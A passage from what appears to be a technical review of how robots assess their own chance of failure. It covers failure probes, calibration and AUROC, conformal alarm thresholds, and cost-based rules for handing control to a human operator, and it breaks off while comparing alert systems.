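Huang and colleagues conclude that the confidence score remained informative on the real robot, but always forecasting the average success rate for the task would have done slightly better on every task. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows that average exactly in advance. The score might also have ranked the runs well but been badly scaled. Still, these results give a supervisor little reason to prefer the score to the robot's track record on the task.

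Huang and colleagues also tested handoffs in simulation. When the score signalled trouble, a more capable control program, standing in for a human expert, took over for up to four short bursts of movement and then gave control back. Across 300 runs, success rose from 88.7% without help to 94.7% with help in 10% of runs. Helping in a random 9% of runs raised success only to 89.7%, so it mattered which runs got help.

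However, they chose which runs to help by ranking complete recordings of the robot working alone, and a real robot cannot see the rest of its run before asking for help. More handoffs also did not always raise the success rate. Handing off in 30% of runs gave 92.0% success, while handing off at a fixed time in 27% of runs gave 94.0%.

### Learning from failed runs

SAFE uses a probe, a small network that reads the internal features of the network controlling the robot and outputs a failure score. Gu and colleagues noticed that when the control network π0-FAST was failing, its features tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. A probe trained on some tasks might therefore recognise failure on others. Across four simulated settings, the better of their two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best distance-based method. It ran in under a millisecond.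 They also tested SAFE on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, and one of the two versions again did best.

SAFE's training labels are crude, though, because they mark every moment of a failed run as a failure. If the robot carries a carrot well and then drops it beside the bowl, the carrying counts as failure too. Park and colleagues train their probe to compare the moment that looks most like failure in a failed run with the one that looks most like it in a successful run, so the rest of the failed run can look normal. On new tasks with a real arm, the probe's balanced accuracy was 91% in one set and 97% in another, compared with 80% and 88% for whichever version of SAFE did better in each set.

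Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied early warning in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They argue that a probe trained on what happens after a failure learns to recognise failures that have already occurred, such as a carrot lying on the floor, while a supervisor needs a warning before the carrot falls. So they train only on the part of each failed run up to the failure. Gemini, a Google model, labelled the moment in each video when the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over.

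They scored each detector by the share of failures it flagged no later than that moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20. The results on tasks outside the training data were:

| Test | SAFE, recurrent version | SAFE, simpler version | Podolinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 40.4 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
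| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 41.2 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| Simulation, new skills | 30.1 | 23.5 | 39.0 |
| Real arm, new task | 25.1 | 20.2 | 25.8 |

The new training method helped most when the robot needed a skill that was missing from the probe's training data. On the real arm, however, no detector did much better than chance on a new task, and the lead over SAFE there disappeared when Podolinsky and colleagues moved the marked failure times one second later.

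The probe also predicts the type of failure, which could help an operator decide what to look at first. On the real arm, it identified the type correctly 54% of the time for familiar tasks, averaged across types, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common type. For new tasks, its accuracy was only 22%.

VLA-FAIL can miss a smooth reach for the wrong object, which may matter more in some settings than in others. According to the labels, acting on the wrong object or control caused 37% of failures in one simulated benchmark but about 1% on the real arm, where 57% were failed grasps.

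### Retraining the robot's own confidence

A probe does not change the robot's behaviour. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, instead tried changing OpenVLA itself so that its action probabilities would reflect success at the task. The training pairs a moment from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through, and adjusts the network until its confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful run. If the two confidence values are 0.70 and 0.65, the gap is 0.15 too small, and the training penalty is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225.

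Retraining the network raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.74 on 100 simulated test cases, averaged over three training runs. Three probes on the unchanged network scored between 0.61 and 0.64. The retrained network's improvement over two of them was statistically clear, but its improvement over the simplest, a linear probe with 4,097 parameters, was not (estimated difference 0.096, 95% interval −0.011 to 0.202). On the 50 cases Godwin had used to choose settings, all three probes scored higher than the retrained network, at 0.70 to 0.74 against 0.63.

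Retraining also seems to have made the robot slightly worse at its task. The original network completed 58 of the 100 test cases, and the three retrained versions completed 58, 54 and 53. The average drop of three cases could be chance, but retraining could plausibly have caused it. Training that lowers the probability of one movement can make the robot choose another, and some of the movements in failed runs were good.

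CalVLA shows that training can make action probabilities informative, but a supervisor would have little reason to choose it over a linear probe, which is simpler, may be just as accurate and cannot make the robot fail more often. Neither method has yet been used to trigger a real handoff, since Godwin tested only how well the scores ranked runs in simulation.

### How much warning there is

A warning helps a handoff only if it leaves the operator enough time to act, but these studies rarely measure that time in seconds. Gu and colleagues marked by hand when each failed simulation run went wrong and found that SAFE's alarms could come before that point. Park and colleagues report alarms close to the start of the failure.

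In simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, their probe flagged 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones, with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 20% of successful runs. These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because they come only from the 7 of 14 tests in which the calibration procedure could find an acceptable threshold. They also rely on a generous definition of "in time" that includes alarms raised at the very moment of failure.

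Seligmann and colleagues object to this way of measuring because a robot that misses a grasp may try again and succeed, which makes the choice of a "moment of failure" arbitrary. They instead measure the percentage of a failed run that has passed when the alarm comes, and count a missed failure as 100%. Averaged over different thresholds, their detector's result on the real-robot tasks ranged from 8% to 49%. This measure doesn't require deciding when the failure began, but it also doesn't show whether the alarm came first. An alarm a quarter of the way through a 20-second run comes after 5 seconds, which is too late if the robot dropped the cup after 4.

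The tasks themselves limit how much warning is possible. On Podolinsky and colleagues' real arm, failed grasps happened on average 4.7 seconds into the run, so even an alarm at the very start would have given an operator only that long to react. A probe needs about a millisecond or less, so its speed matters little. Speed matters much more when a general vision-language model watches the video instead. Park and colleagues tested one that took 2.3 seconds per check, about half of those 4.7 seconds, and was less accurate than their probe.

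A robot arm can make up for a short warning by stopping. In Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstrations, the arm pauses as soon as the score crosses the threshold and continues after a correction. In one, the arm would have missed a mushroom and hit the table, but a nudge towards the mushroom led to a successful grasp. An arm paused above a table can wait until an operator is ready, but a robot pouring hot water or driving down a slope may not be able to stop safely and would need a warning well before the failure.

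## How can a self-assessment be tested, and how does it go wrong?

Even an early warning is of little use if most warnings are false. To test a robot's self-assessment, a tester has to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. The comparison measures calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed success, and discrimination, which is how well a score separates the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail.

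### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of attempts that succeeded. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose a robot forecasts a 90% chance of success for 60 attempts, of which 48 succeed (80%), and a 30% chance for 40 attempts, of which 14 succeed (35%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

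The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures a monitor catches against the share of successes it wrongly flags at each alarm threshold.

A robot's self-assessment can score perfectly on calibration error and badly on AUROC. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time and reports "95%" before every attempt, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because every attempt gets the same score. A supervisor with 1,000 of these reports cannot use them to pick out the 50 attempts that need a human.

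Another robot might report 51% before every success and 49% before every failure. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 49 points. In the earlier search mission, the operator could complete 70% of the legs by remote control, so a supervisor who took these reports literally would take over every leg, including those the robot would have completed.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A tester can use past outcomes to estimate how often the robot succeeds at each score, then replace the score with that success rate. This cannot improve discrimination if the scores stay in the same order.

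Calibration also depends on the mix of conditions. The search robot completed 84 of its 100 legs, so a constant forecast of 84% would be perfectly calibrated for the whole mission. But the forecast would be 11 points too low on open ground and 44 points too high on rubble, and a tester who reports only the overall figure will miss these errors.

AUROC can mislead too. In one set of simulated household tasks in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), failed runs continue until time runs out, while successful runs end sooner. A monitor that used only elapsed time could flag every failure and wrongly flag only 10% of successes, but it would have to wait until most successful runs had ended. When Jadhav and colleagues compared scores only up to the length of the shortest success, this monitor's AUROC fell to 0.5. They also compared runs only within the same task,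 so that a monitor could not score well just by identifying the harder tasks.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails 50 times. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes. It therefore raises 140 alarms, 45 for failures and 95 for successes, so only 32% of the alarms are real. It misses the other 5 failures.

The share of real alarms depends heavily on how often the robot fails, even if the monitor stays the same:

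| Failures in 1,000 attempts | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

Developers often test monitors on roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, as in the first row. A monitor that looks trustworthy in such a test may give mostly false alarms when used on a robot that rarely fails. If the robot improves and the monitor doesn't, each alarm also becomes less likely to be correct.

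*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), bounds the chance of a failure without warning by the monitor's miss rate times the robot's failure rate. Here the miss rate is 10% and the failure rate is 5%, so the bound is 5 in 1,000. A team that can accept only 1 in 1,000 needs a miss rate of 2%. Lowering the alarm threshold can achieve this, but will usually produce more false alarms.

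### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that limits how often a particular kind of error occurs. Suppose a team records 99 failures, notes the highest failure score in each, and sets the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest of these scores. If the next failure is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is a 5% chance that it lands in the bottom five places, below the threshold, and the monitor misses the failure.

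Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to tune warnings for drivers and for a grasping robot. The limit on missed failures holds even when the underlying score is bad, because a bad score only leads to more false alarms. A monitor that always raises an alarm also satisfies the limit, so the limit means little unless the tester reports the false alarms too.

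The guarantee also holds only on average, and misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, which could have many missed warnings at once. They found little clustering in two sets of real driving data.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that use a large language model to plan. Suppose someone tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot proceeds as follows:

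1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from 400 practice scenarios with known correct answers. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method chooses a threshold that would have kept the correct option in at least 341 of the 400. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both options remain, so the robot asks. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of practice scenarios.

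In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of its 50 trials but asked for help in 92% of them. A version that never asked for help succeeded in 38%. A robot can therefore roughly meet its target while leaving many of the decisions to a person.

The guarantee covers only the choice of action. Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses, such as picking up a bowl without dropping it, and that the person gives the right answer when asked. When they tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

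Which error the threshold limits also matters. Many robot monitors use thresholds set from successful runs alone, which are easier to collect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes this approach for a two-armed robot. The approach limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would still meet the limit.

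### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that old and new cases are "exchangeable", meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A change in a robot's surroundings can easily break this assumption. Suppose a threshold misses 2% of failures on open ground and 17% of failures on rubble. If 20% of the recorded failures happened on rubble, the overall miss rate is the promised 5%. If the robot moves to a site where half of its failures happen on rubble, the miss rate rises to 9.5%, even though the robot and monitor are unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same effect for prediction in general, with the error rate exceeding its target when harder cases become more common. Worn parts and drifting sensors can have a similar effect.

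A change can also damage the ranking of the scores, which a new threshold cannot fix. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real arms controlled by four vision-language-action models. They fitted a monitor to one task, then tested it on another that had its own version of the control network. The average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The monitor was weak to begin with because it had learned from only ten runs, and for one of the four models it was no worse after the switch.

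One newer way to deal with change is to include likely changes in the data beforehand. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to the data for SAFE, the failure probe that reads a control network's internal features. This improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, as measured partly by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. For the control network π0 on the real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another network, π0-FAST, on the real arm, the improved monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. The method does not restore the formal guarantee, and it may not help with changes that nobody thought to include.

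Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. In Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, a robot predicts an expert's next movement, puts an interval around the prediction, and asks for help when the interval is wide. The interval widens each time the expert's actual movement falls outside it and narrows by one-ninth as much each time the movement falls inside, so over time about one movement in ten falls outside. In one experiment, the robot asked for more help when the expert switched from wiping a drawing in straight lines to wiping it in zigzags. The one-in-ten rate holds only over the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. A search robot may not get enough feedback in a single mission for the rate to settle.

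Jadhav and colleagues update the score itself by refitting the monitor's last layer after each run, using the outcome. Across the runs after a switch, the updated monitor's average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for a fixed monitor. It had no advantage in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 it led by 0.71 to 0.51. When nothing changed, the fixed monitor did better on the original task, by 0.62 to 0.56. A team that knows its robot will do one task in steady conditions may therefore be better off with a fixed monitor.

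### Why failures stay silent

An error in a robot's model of the world can make both its plan and its self-assessment wrong. Suppose the model gives the robot a 95% chance of crossing each of three patches of gravel, but the real chance is 60%. The planner picks the route across all three because it looks short and safe. The simulations then give the route about an 86% chance of success, when the real chance is about 22%. Running 10,000 simulations instead of ten would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

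Planning can make this worse. A planner looks for the route with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose routes where the model is too optimistic. Even if the model's errors average zero over all routes, its forecasts for the chosen ones will probably be too high. To detect this, the robot needs evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement of its actual progress. A tester needs real outcomes for the same reason. Israelsen and colleagues describe every evaluation of competence as ultimately a comparison of expected outcomes with observed ones.

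A robot fails without warning in unfamiliar conditions when it treats them like the most similar ones it has encountered. For example, the simulated robot with the damaged wheel predicted success because it had encountered only milder damage.

Assessments also become outdated. This can happen within seconds, as when debris falls across a route the robot has already assessed, or over months, as developers update the robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of safety research on robots that handle objects, warns that an update can improve a robot's abilities while changing its confidence scores and the points at which it asks for help. The review recommends stating which changes require new tests.

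Finally, the standard of success may be too narrow. A robot can correctly forecast that it will put a glass on a shelf and still grip it hard enough to crack it. Kim and colleagues stress that completing a task is different from completing it safely, because a run that completes the task can include near misses, unstable grasps or too much force. Conversely, a robot that notices a risk and stops may fail at the task without doing harm. If the tester uses the same narrow standard as the robot, the forecast for the cracked glass counts as correct, and the run is not counted among the silent failures.

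### A second model to check the first

One way to look for silent failures is to train a second model to estimate whether the first one is right. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, did this with assumption tracking, the method that predicts success from the software's broken assumptions and similar past runs. The first model predicts success if it puts the chance above 50%, and failure otherwise. The second estimates the probability that this prediction is correct, using four inputs:

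- how far the present situation is from the most similar examples in the training data
- how confident the first model is
- how much of the expected total time or cost the robot has already used
- how much of the task the robot has completed

They tested it on the simulated robot that drives to its charger and the real arm that arranges blocks:

| Method | Driving: AUROC | Driving: calibration error | Arm: AUROC | Arm: calibration error |
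|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model, scores relabelled (Platt calibration) | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| First model with extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The second row shows relabelling at work. On the arm, it removed nearly all of the calibration error and left discrimination unchanged.

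The jump from 0.774 to 0.948 on the arm is harder to interpret because the two AUROCs measure different things. The 0.774 measures how well the first model separates successful attempts from failed ones, while the 0.948 measures how well the second model separates the first model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The result shows that a supervisor could use the second model to judge when to be wary of a forecast, but not that forecasts of success improved by that much. Cao and colleagues leave how to combine the two models to future work.

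The second model also needed extra data. With those data, the first model had a higher AUROC than the second on the driving task, but worse calibration. On the arm, the first model did worse than the second on both measures, even with the extra data.

The first model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. When the second model used only this confidence, its AUROC was just 0.57 on both tasks. The share of the task completed did better, at 0.69 for driving and 0.75 for the arm. This makes sense because predictions get easier as a task nears its end, but a handoff then has the least time to help. It would be useful to know how well the second model does in the first half of a task.

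### What a test report should contain

A list of possible measures comes from Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*. Kim and colleagues add measures of how well a monitor's alarms work as a trigger for human help. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a report should include at least the following:

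| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The standard of success, including limits on force, collisions and time | A forecast can be right by a bad standard |
| The robot, software version, test conditions and data used to set the threshold | The results may not hold after a change |
| The number of attempts and failures | These determine how many alarms are real and how precise the results are |
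| Calibration error and AUROC, for each type of condition | An overall figure can hide large errors |
| The share of failures caught and successes flagged, at the threshold in use | AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody will use |
| The time between the alarm and the failure | A late alarm cannot support a handoff |
| The success rate on accepted tasks at different rates of refusal | This shows what the robot gains by declining tasks |
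| The number of handoffs, who started them and how often the task then succeeded | An alarm is useful only if the response to it helps |

The search robot illustrates the success rate on accepted tasks. If it accepts all 100 legs, it completes 84% of them. If it declines the 20 rubble legs, it completes 95% of the remaining 80. Declining 20 legs at random would leave the rate at about 84%, so the 11-point difference comes from the self-assessment.

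A test that includes few failures leaves a monitor's true miss rate uncertain. If a monitor misses 5 of 50 failures, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. Even if it catches all 30 failures in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be nearly 10%.

Recording who started each handoff helps find silent failures. Norton and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical work, a high share of handoffs started by the human points to poor performance. If operators keep taking over when the robot has raised no alarm, they may be seeing problems that its self-assessment misses, or they may just prefer to drive, so someone has to review those cases.

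Handoffs make false alarms harder to count, because once a person takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have succeeded alone. Where a failure would do little damage, testers can let the robot continue after a random sample of its alarms and count how many of those attempts succeed. If the robot is on a steep slope or near people, testers would have to use simulation or a test site where failure is harmless.

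## When is a low self-assessment a good enough reason to hand over control?

Whether a robot with a 75% chance of success should hand over control depends on what would happen after the handoff. The operator may do no better than the robot, and the handoff itself takes time and attention. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the robot's chance of success is therefore not enough to decide who should be in control.

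### The cost rule

Suppose the robot would succeed with probability *r* and the operator with probability *h*. A failure costs *F*, whoever causes it. A handoff costs *C*, which covers the delay, the interruption and the operator's effort. The expected costs are:

- if the robot keeps control: (1 − *r*) × *F*
- if the robot hands over: (1 − *h*) × *F* + *C*

A handoff is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by *F* and rearranging gives the rule:

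hand over if *r* < *h* − *C* ÷ *F*

Suppose the penalty is 100 for a failure and 6 for a handoff, and the probability of success is 0.75 for the robot, 0.95 for an attentive operator and 0.80 for a distracted one.

| Operator | Threshold for a handoff | Expected cost if the robot keeps control | Expected cost of a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (0.95) | 0.89 | 25 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Distracted (0.80) | 0.74 | 25 | 20 + 6 = 26 |

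The robot should hand over control to the attentive operator but not to the distracted one, even though its self-assessment is the same in both cases. The distracted operator would still do slightly better than the robot, but the gain of 5 is smaller than the loss of 6 from the handoff.

The threshold also depends on how bad a failure would be. If the penalty for a failure is only 20, the threshold for the attentive operator drops from 0.89 to 0.65. If the penalty for a failure is no greater than that for a handoff, even a robot that is certain to fail should keep going.

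In the earlier search mission, the operator completed 70% of the legs on any ground, while the robot completed 95% on open ground and 40% on rubble. With a failure cost of 100 and a handoff cost of 6, the robot should hand over when its chance of success is below 0.64, which here means only on rubble. This holds for any handoff cost below 30.

The rule needs a probability, so a robot must first convert the margin score from its simulations into one. Errors in the probability matter only when they put it on the wrong side of the threshold. If the robot reports 0.75 but its real chance of success is 0.60, it still correctly hands over to the attentive operator, but it wrongly keeps control when paired with the distracted one, which raises the expected loss from 26 to 40. The rule also assumes that a failure causes the same loss whoever is driving. A robot that stops when it gets into trouble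 may do less damage than a person who drives on, in which case the rule needs a separate failure loss for each driver.

Many robots ask for help whenever their uncertainty passes a threshold that designers have tuned by hand. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) contrasts this simpler rule with minimising an explicit cost for human effort. The threshold may work well for the operators and tasks in the designers' tests, but it does not change when a tired operator replaces a fresh one.

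### Choosing a level of autonomy at every step

On a long route, one handoff affects the next. The robot might cross three patches of rubble under one spell of manual control and pay for a single handoff, or take a longer route that avoids the rubble and needs no handoff at all. Connor Basich and colleagues developed a planning method for such sequences in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). Their robot chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy at each step:

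| Level | What the human does |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action |
| Verified autonomy | Approves or refuses the action beforehand |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can override the robot |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing |

The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, including the cost of the human's effort. To do this, it has to predict how the human will respond. If it expects the human to override a supervised action 20% of the time, it plans for an 80% chance that its own action will go ahead and a 20% chance that the human will do something else. It learns these probabilities from the human's approvals, refusals and overrides.

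*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a later account of the method, includes a simulated self-driving car and assigns penalties to the human's involvement. Manual control has a penalty of 10, approving or refusing an action 2, and supervising 1. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. If the human objects to a manoeuvre half the time, the average penalty is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for supervision and 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for asking first, plus the penalty for whatever the car does instead after a refusal. If the human objects only one time in 20, the averages are 1.5 for supervision and 2.15 for asking first. The car should therefore ask first when objections are common and proceed under supervision when they are rare.

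The car also learned to choose routes on which it needed less help. After 100 simulated trips around Amherst, Massachusetts, it tended to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads made human involvement more likely. It could not have learned to do this using a rule that treats each handoff separately.

A robot that predicts lower costs at a higher level of autonomy needs the human's permission to try it and can move up only one level at a time. Basich and colleagues prove that a robot that starts within the limits the human accepts will never exceed them. They also prove that it will eventually settle on the lowest-cost level for every action in every situation if it encounters each one often enough, the human's responses follow a stable pattern and the human allows every level along the way.

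In Basich and colleagues' simulations, the car learned fairly quickly. On one fixed route, it needed fewer than 40 responses from the simulated human to bring its average cost clearly below that of a car that always drove under supervision and did not plan for overrides. Learning to pass a parked truck by driving in the oncoming lane took slightly more than 100 overrides. In that test, the car had to meet a stricter requirement before trying a higher level, because a mistake could cause a crash.

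### What the human believes about the robot

Basich and colleagues define "competence" unusually, as the optimal level of autonomy for an action in a given situation, assuming the robot knows exactly how the human tends to respond. Competence in this sense depends on the human as well as the robot. They acknowledge that the system is therefore "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be".

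Suppose a robot can open a heavy door 95% of the time, but its supervisor thinks it will damage the door and always refuses permission. The robot will learn to leave the door to the supervisor, and by Basich and colleagues' definition this is the right level of autonomy. A supervisor who trusts the robot too much may instead let it work unsupervised on doors it often damages. In the simulations, the human never overrides an unsupervised action, so the robot would get no feedback to correct the mistake.

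The lower costs in the driving simulations therefore show that the car learned how much freedom its simulated human would give it, but not that it got better at driving or that a real supervisor would have been right to give it that freedom.

Basich and colleagues see an advantage in relying on the human's judgement, because the robot can respect a limit without knowing the reason for it. For example, the robot's sensors may not detect black ice on a pavement, but a person who knows about the ice can refuse to let the robot go there alone. A self-assessment computed from the robot's own model would not account for this danger.

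They also argue that their definition avoids arbitrary thresholds on a performance score. This is only partly convincing, because designers still have to choose the costs. Halving the cost of an override will make the robot proceed under supervision in situations where it would otherwise have asked first. Still, costs are easier to debate than a threshold on an uncertainty score, since a supervisor can say how disruptive an interruption is.

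The method relies on the human knowing the robot well enough to stop any action it cannot perform. Basich and colleagues suggest training and standard criteria for feedback to achieve this. These may work for a delivery robot that encounters the same doors every day, but a search-and-rescue supervisor watching a poor video feed will often not know which actions to stop.

### Learning what the human pays attention to

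A human's responses can look random to a robot that does not consider the same factors. Suppose a supervisor approves half of a robot's requests to open closed doors and refuses the rest. If the robot records only whether a door is open or closed, it cannot predict the answer. If it also records the door's size, it may find that the supervisor approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one.

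Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, gave the robot a way to find such missing details. It works as follows:

1. The robot finds a situation that it has met at least 30 times but in which it still cannot predict the human's response.
2. It searches the sensor data that its planner does not yet use for details that correlate with the responses.
3. It trains a new predictor with the most promising detail, using 75% of the recorded responses.
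4. It adds the detail to its planning model if the new predictor does sufficiently better on the other 25%.

The experimenters tested this with a simulated robot delivering packages on a campus. At first, the robot considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered visibility at the crosswalks, the size of the doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. To make the test harder, the experimenters included misleading details, such as door colours that matched door sizes in one building.

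When the deliveries varied, the improved robot learned to use the best level of autonomy in nearly all situations, while the original version improved by only a few percentage points. When the robot made the same delivery every time, it crossed only one street and never learned that visibility mattered. A robot that predicts its supervisor well on a familiar route may therefore do so badly on a new one.

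*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, develops the method further and tries it on a physical mobile robot. It proves that the search for missing details eventually ends if the robot's sensors record everything the human considers. This condition would fail if a supervisor refused a request because of something the sensors don't record, such as a radio message about a gas leak.

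Better predictions of human behaviour do not always lead to better decisions about control. In one of Basich and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car waits behind a parked truck because passing it would mean entering the oncoming lane. The driver is more likely to take over if other cars are waiting behind, even when waiting is the safe choice. A car that learns this pattern may start handing over control whenever a queue forms. Its predictions of the driver would be more accurate, but it would be handing over control in response to social pressure, which might make a crash more likely.

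Real drivers also differ. Basich and colleagues analysed the overrides of two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car. For one type of override, the same feature of the situation correlated at −0.15 with the first driver's behaviour and at 0.26 with the second's. Two drivers are too few to show how much people vary, but a robot that has learned one supervisor's habits should probably not assume that the next supervisor shares them.

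The human's consistency also matters. In the car simulations, a human who gave the expected response 80% of the time had to provide about twice as many signals as one who did so 90% or 100% of the time before the car reliably chose the best level. A simulated human who started at 60% and improved with each trip needed about as many signals as the more consistent ones, which is encouraging for new supervisors if they improve too.

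### Operators whose performance varies

Basich and colleagues assume that a driver who takes over in the parked-truck simulation will pass the truck successfully. This sets *h* to 1 in the cost rule, which removes the difference between an attentive operator and a distracted one. They allow designers to add fixed restrictions, such as a ban on handing control to a drowsy driver, but someone has to set the drowsiness threshold in advance.

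*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) presents an earlier planning model that includes the operator's attention and workload in its description of the situation. Requests from the robot can change the operator's state, and the operator can take over only in some states. A planner can therefore account for whether the operator is ready or must first stop doing something else.

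A robot usually cannot observe an operator's fatigue or skill directly. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats these as hidden influences on the operator's performance. Its planner allows for this uncertainty when choosing who controls the robot at each step. In a simulated task and a computer game, the planner performed better than traditional methods for sharing control.

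A hidden influence, such as whether the operator is paying attention, can change the decision. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that its operator is attentive and a 30% chance that they are distracted, with the same success rates as before. The operator's overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905, so the threshold is about 0.85. A robot with a 0.82 chance of success should hand over.

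Now suppose the operator takes control and fails. A distracted operator fails four times as often as an attentive one, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this operator is attentive falls from 70% to about 37%. The operator's estimated chance of success falls to about 0.86 and the threshold to about 0.80. The next time the robot again has a 0.82 chance of success, it should keep control, because its estimate of the operator has fallen.

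One failure is weak evidence that an operator drives badly, because the ground may have been unusually hard. If a robot hands over only difficult legs, its operator will fail often, and the robot may wrongly conclude that the operator is a bad driver. To avoid this, it has to compare the operator's results with those expected on ground of that difficulty.

The choice gets harder when robots share an operator. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, by Costen, Gautier and colleagues, addresses this problem. Suppose robot A has a 0.30 chance of success and robot B has a 0.60 chance, while the operator would succeed with probability 0.45 on A's task and 0.95 on B's. After subtracting the handoff cost of 6, helping A is worth 15 − 6 = 9 and helping B is worth 35 − 6 = 29. An operator who can help only one robot should help B, even though A has the lower self-assessment.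 Handing over to an operator who is already busy also has a cost that neither robot can account for if it considers only its own task.

### Asking when help is likely to work

A robot can also learn from experience when asking for help is useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that predicts how much progress a robot will make alone and how much with help. The robot explores a partly unknown area, such as a tunnel, while a remote operator supervises it. When it asks for help, the operator can place a point on a map for it to drive to, after which it continues by itself, so the handoff is much shorter than a switch to full manual control.

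A neural network takes as input the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored and a map of nearby obstacles. It predicts how much progress the robot will make without help and whether the operator's help would work, then decides whether to send an alert. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 134 recorded episodes from a simulator, using rewards for exploring new ground and for alerts that led to useful help. The network learned to send most of its alerts when it predicted little progress without help. In those situations, it was more likely to send an alert when it predicted that help would work.

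They compared this system with three others in simulation:

- The threshold system sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores nothing new for 10 seconds.
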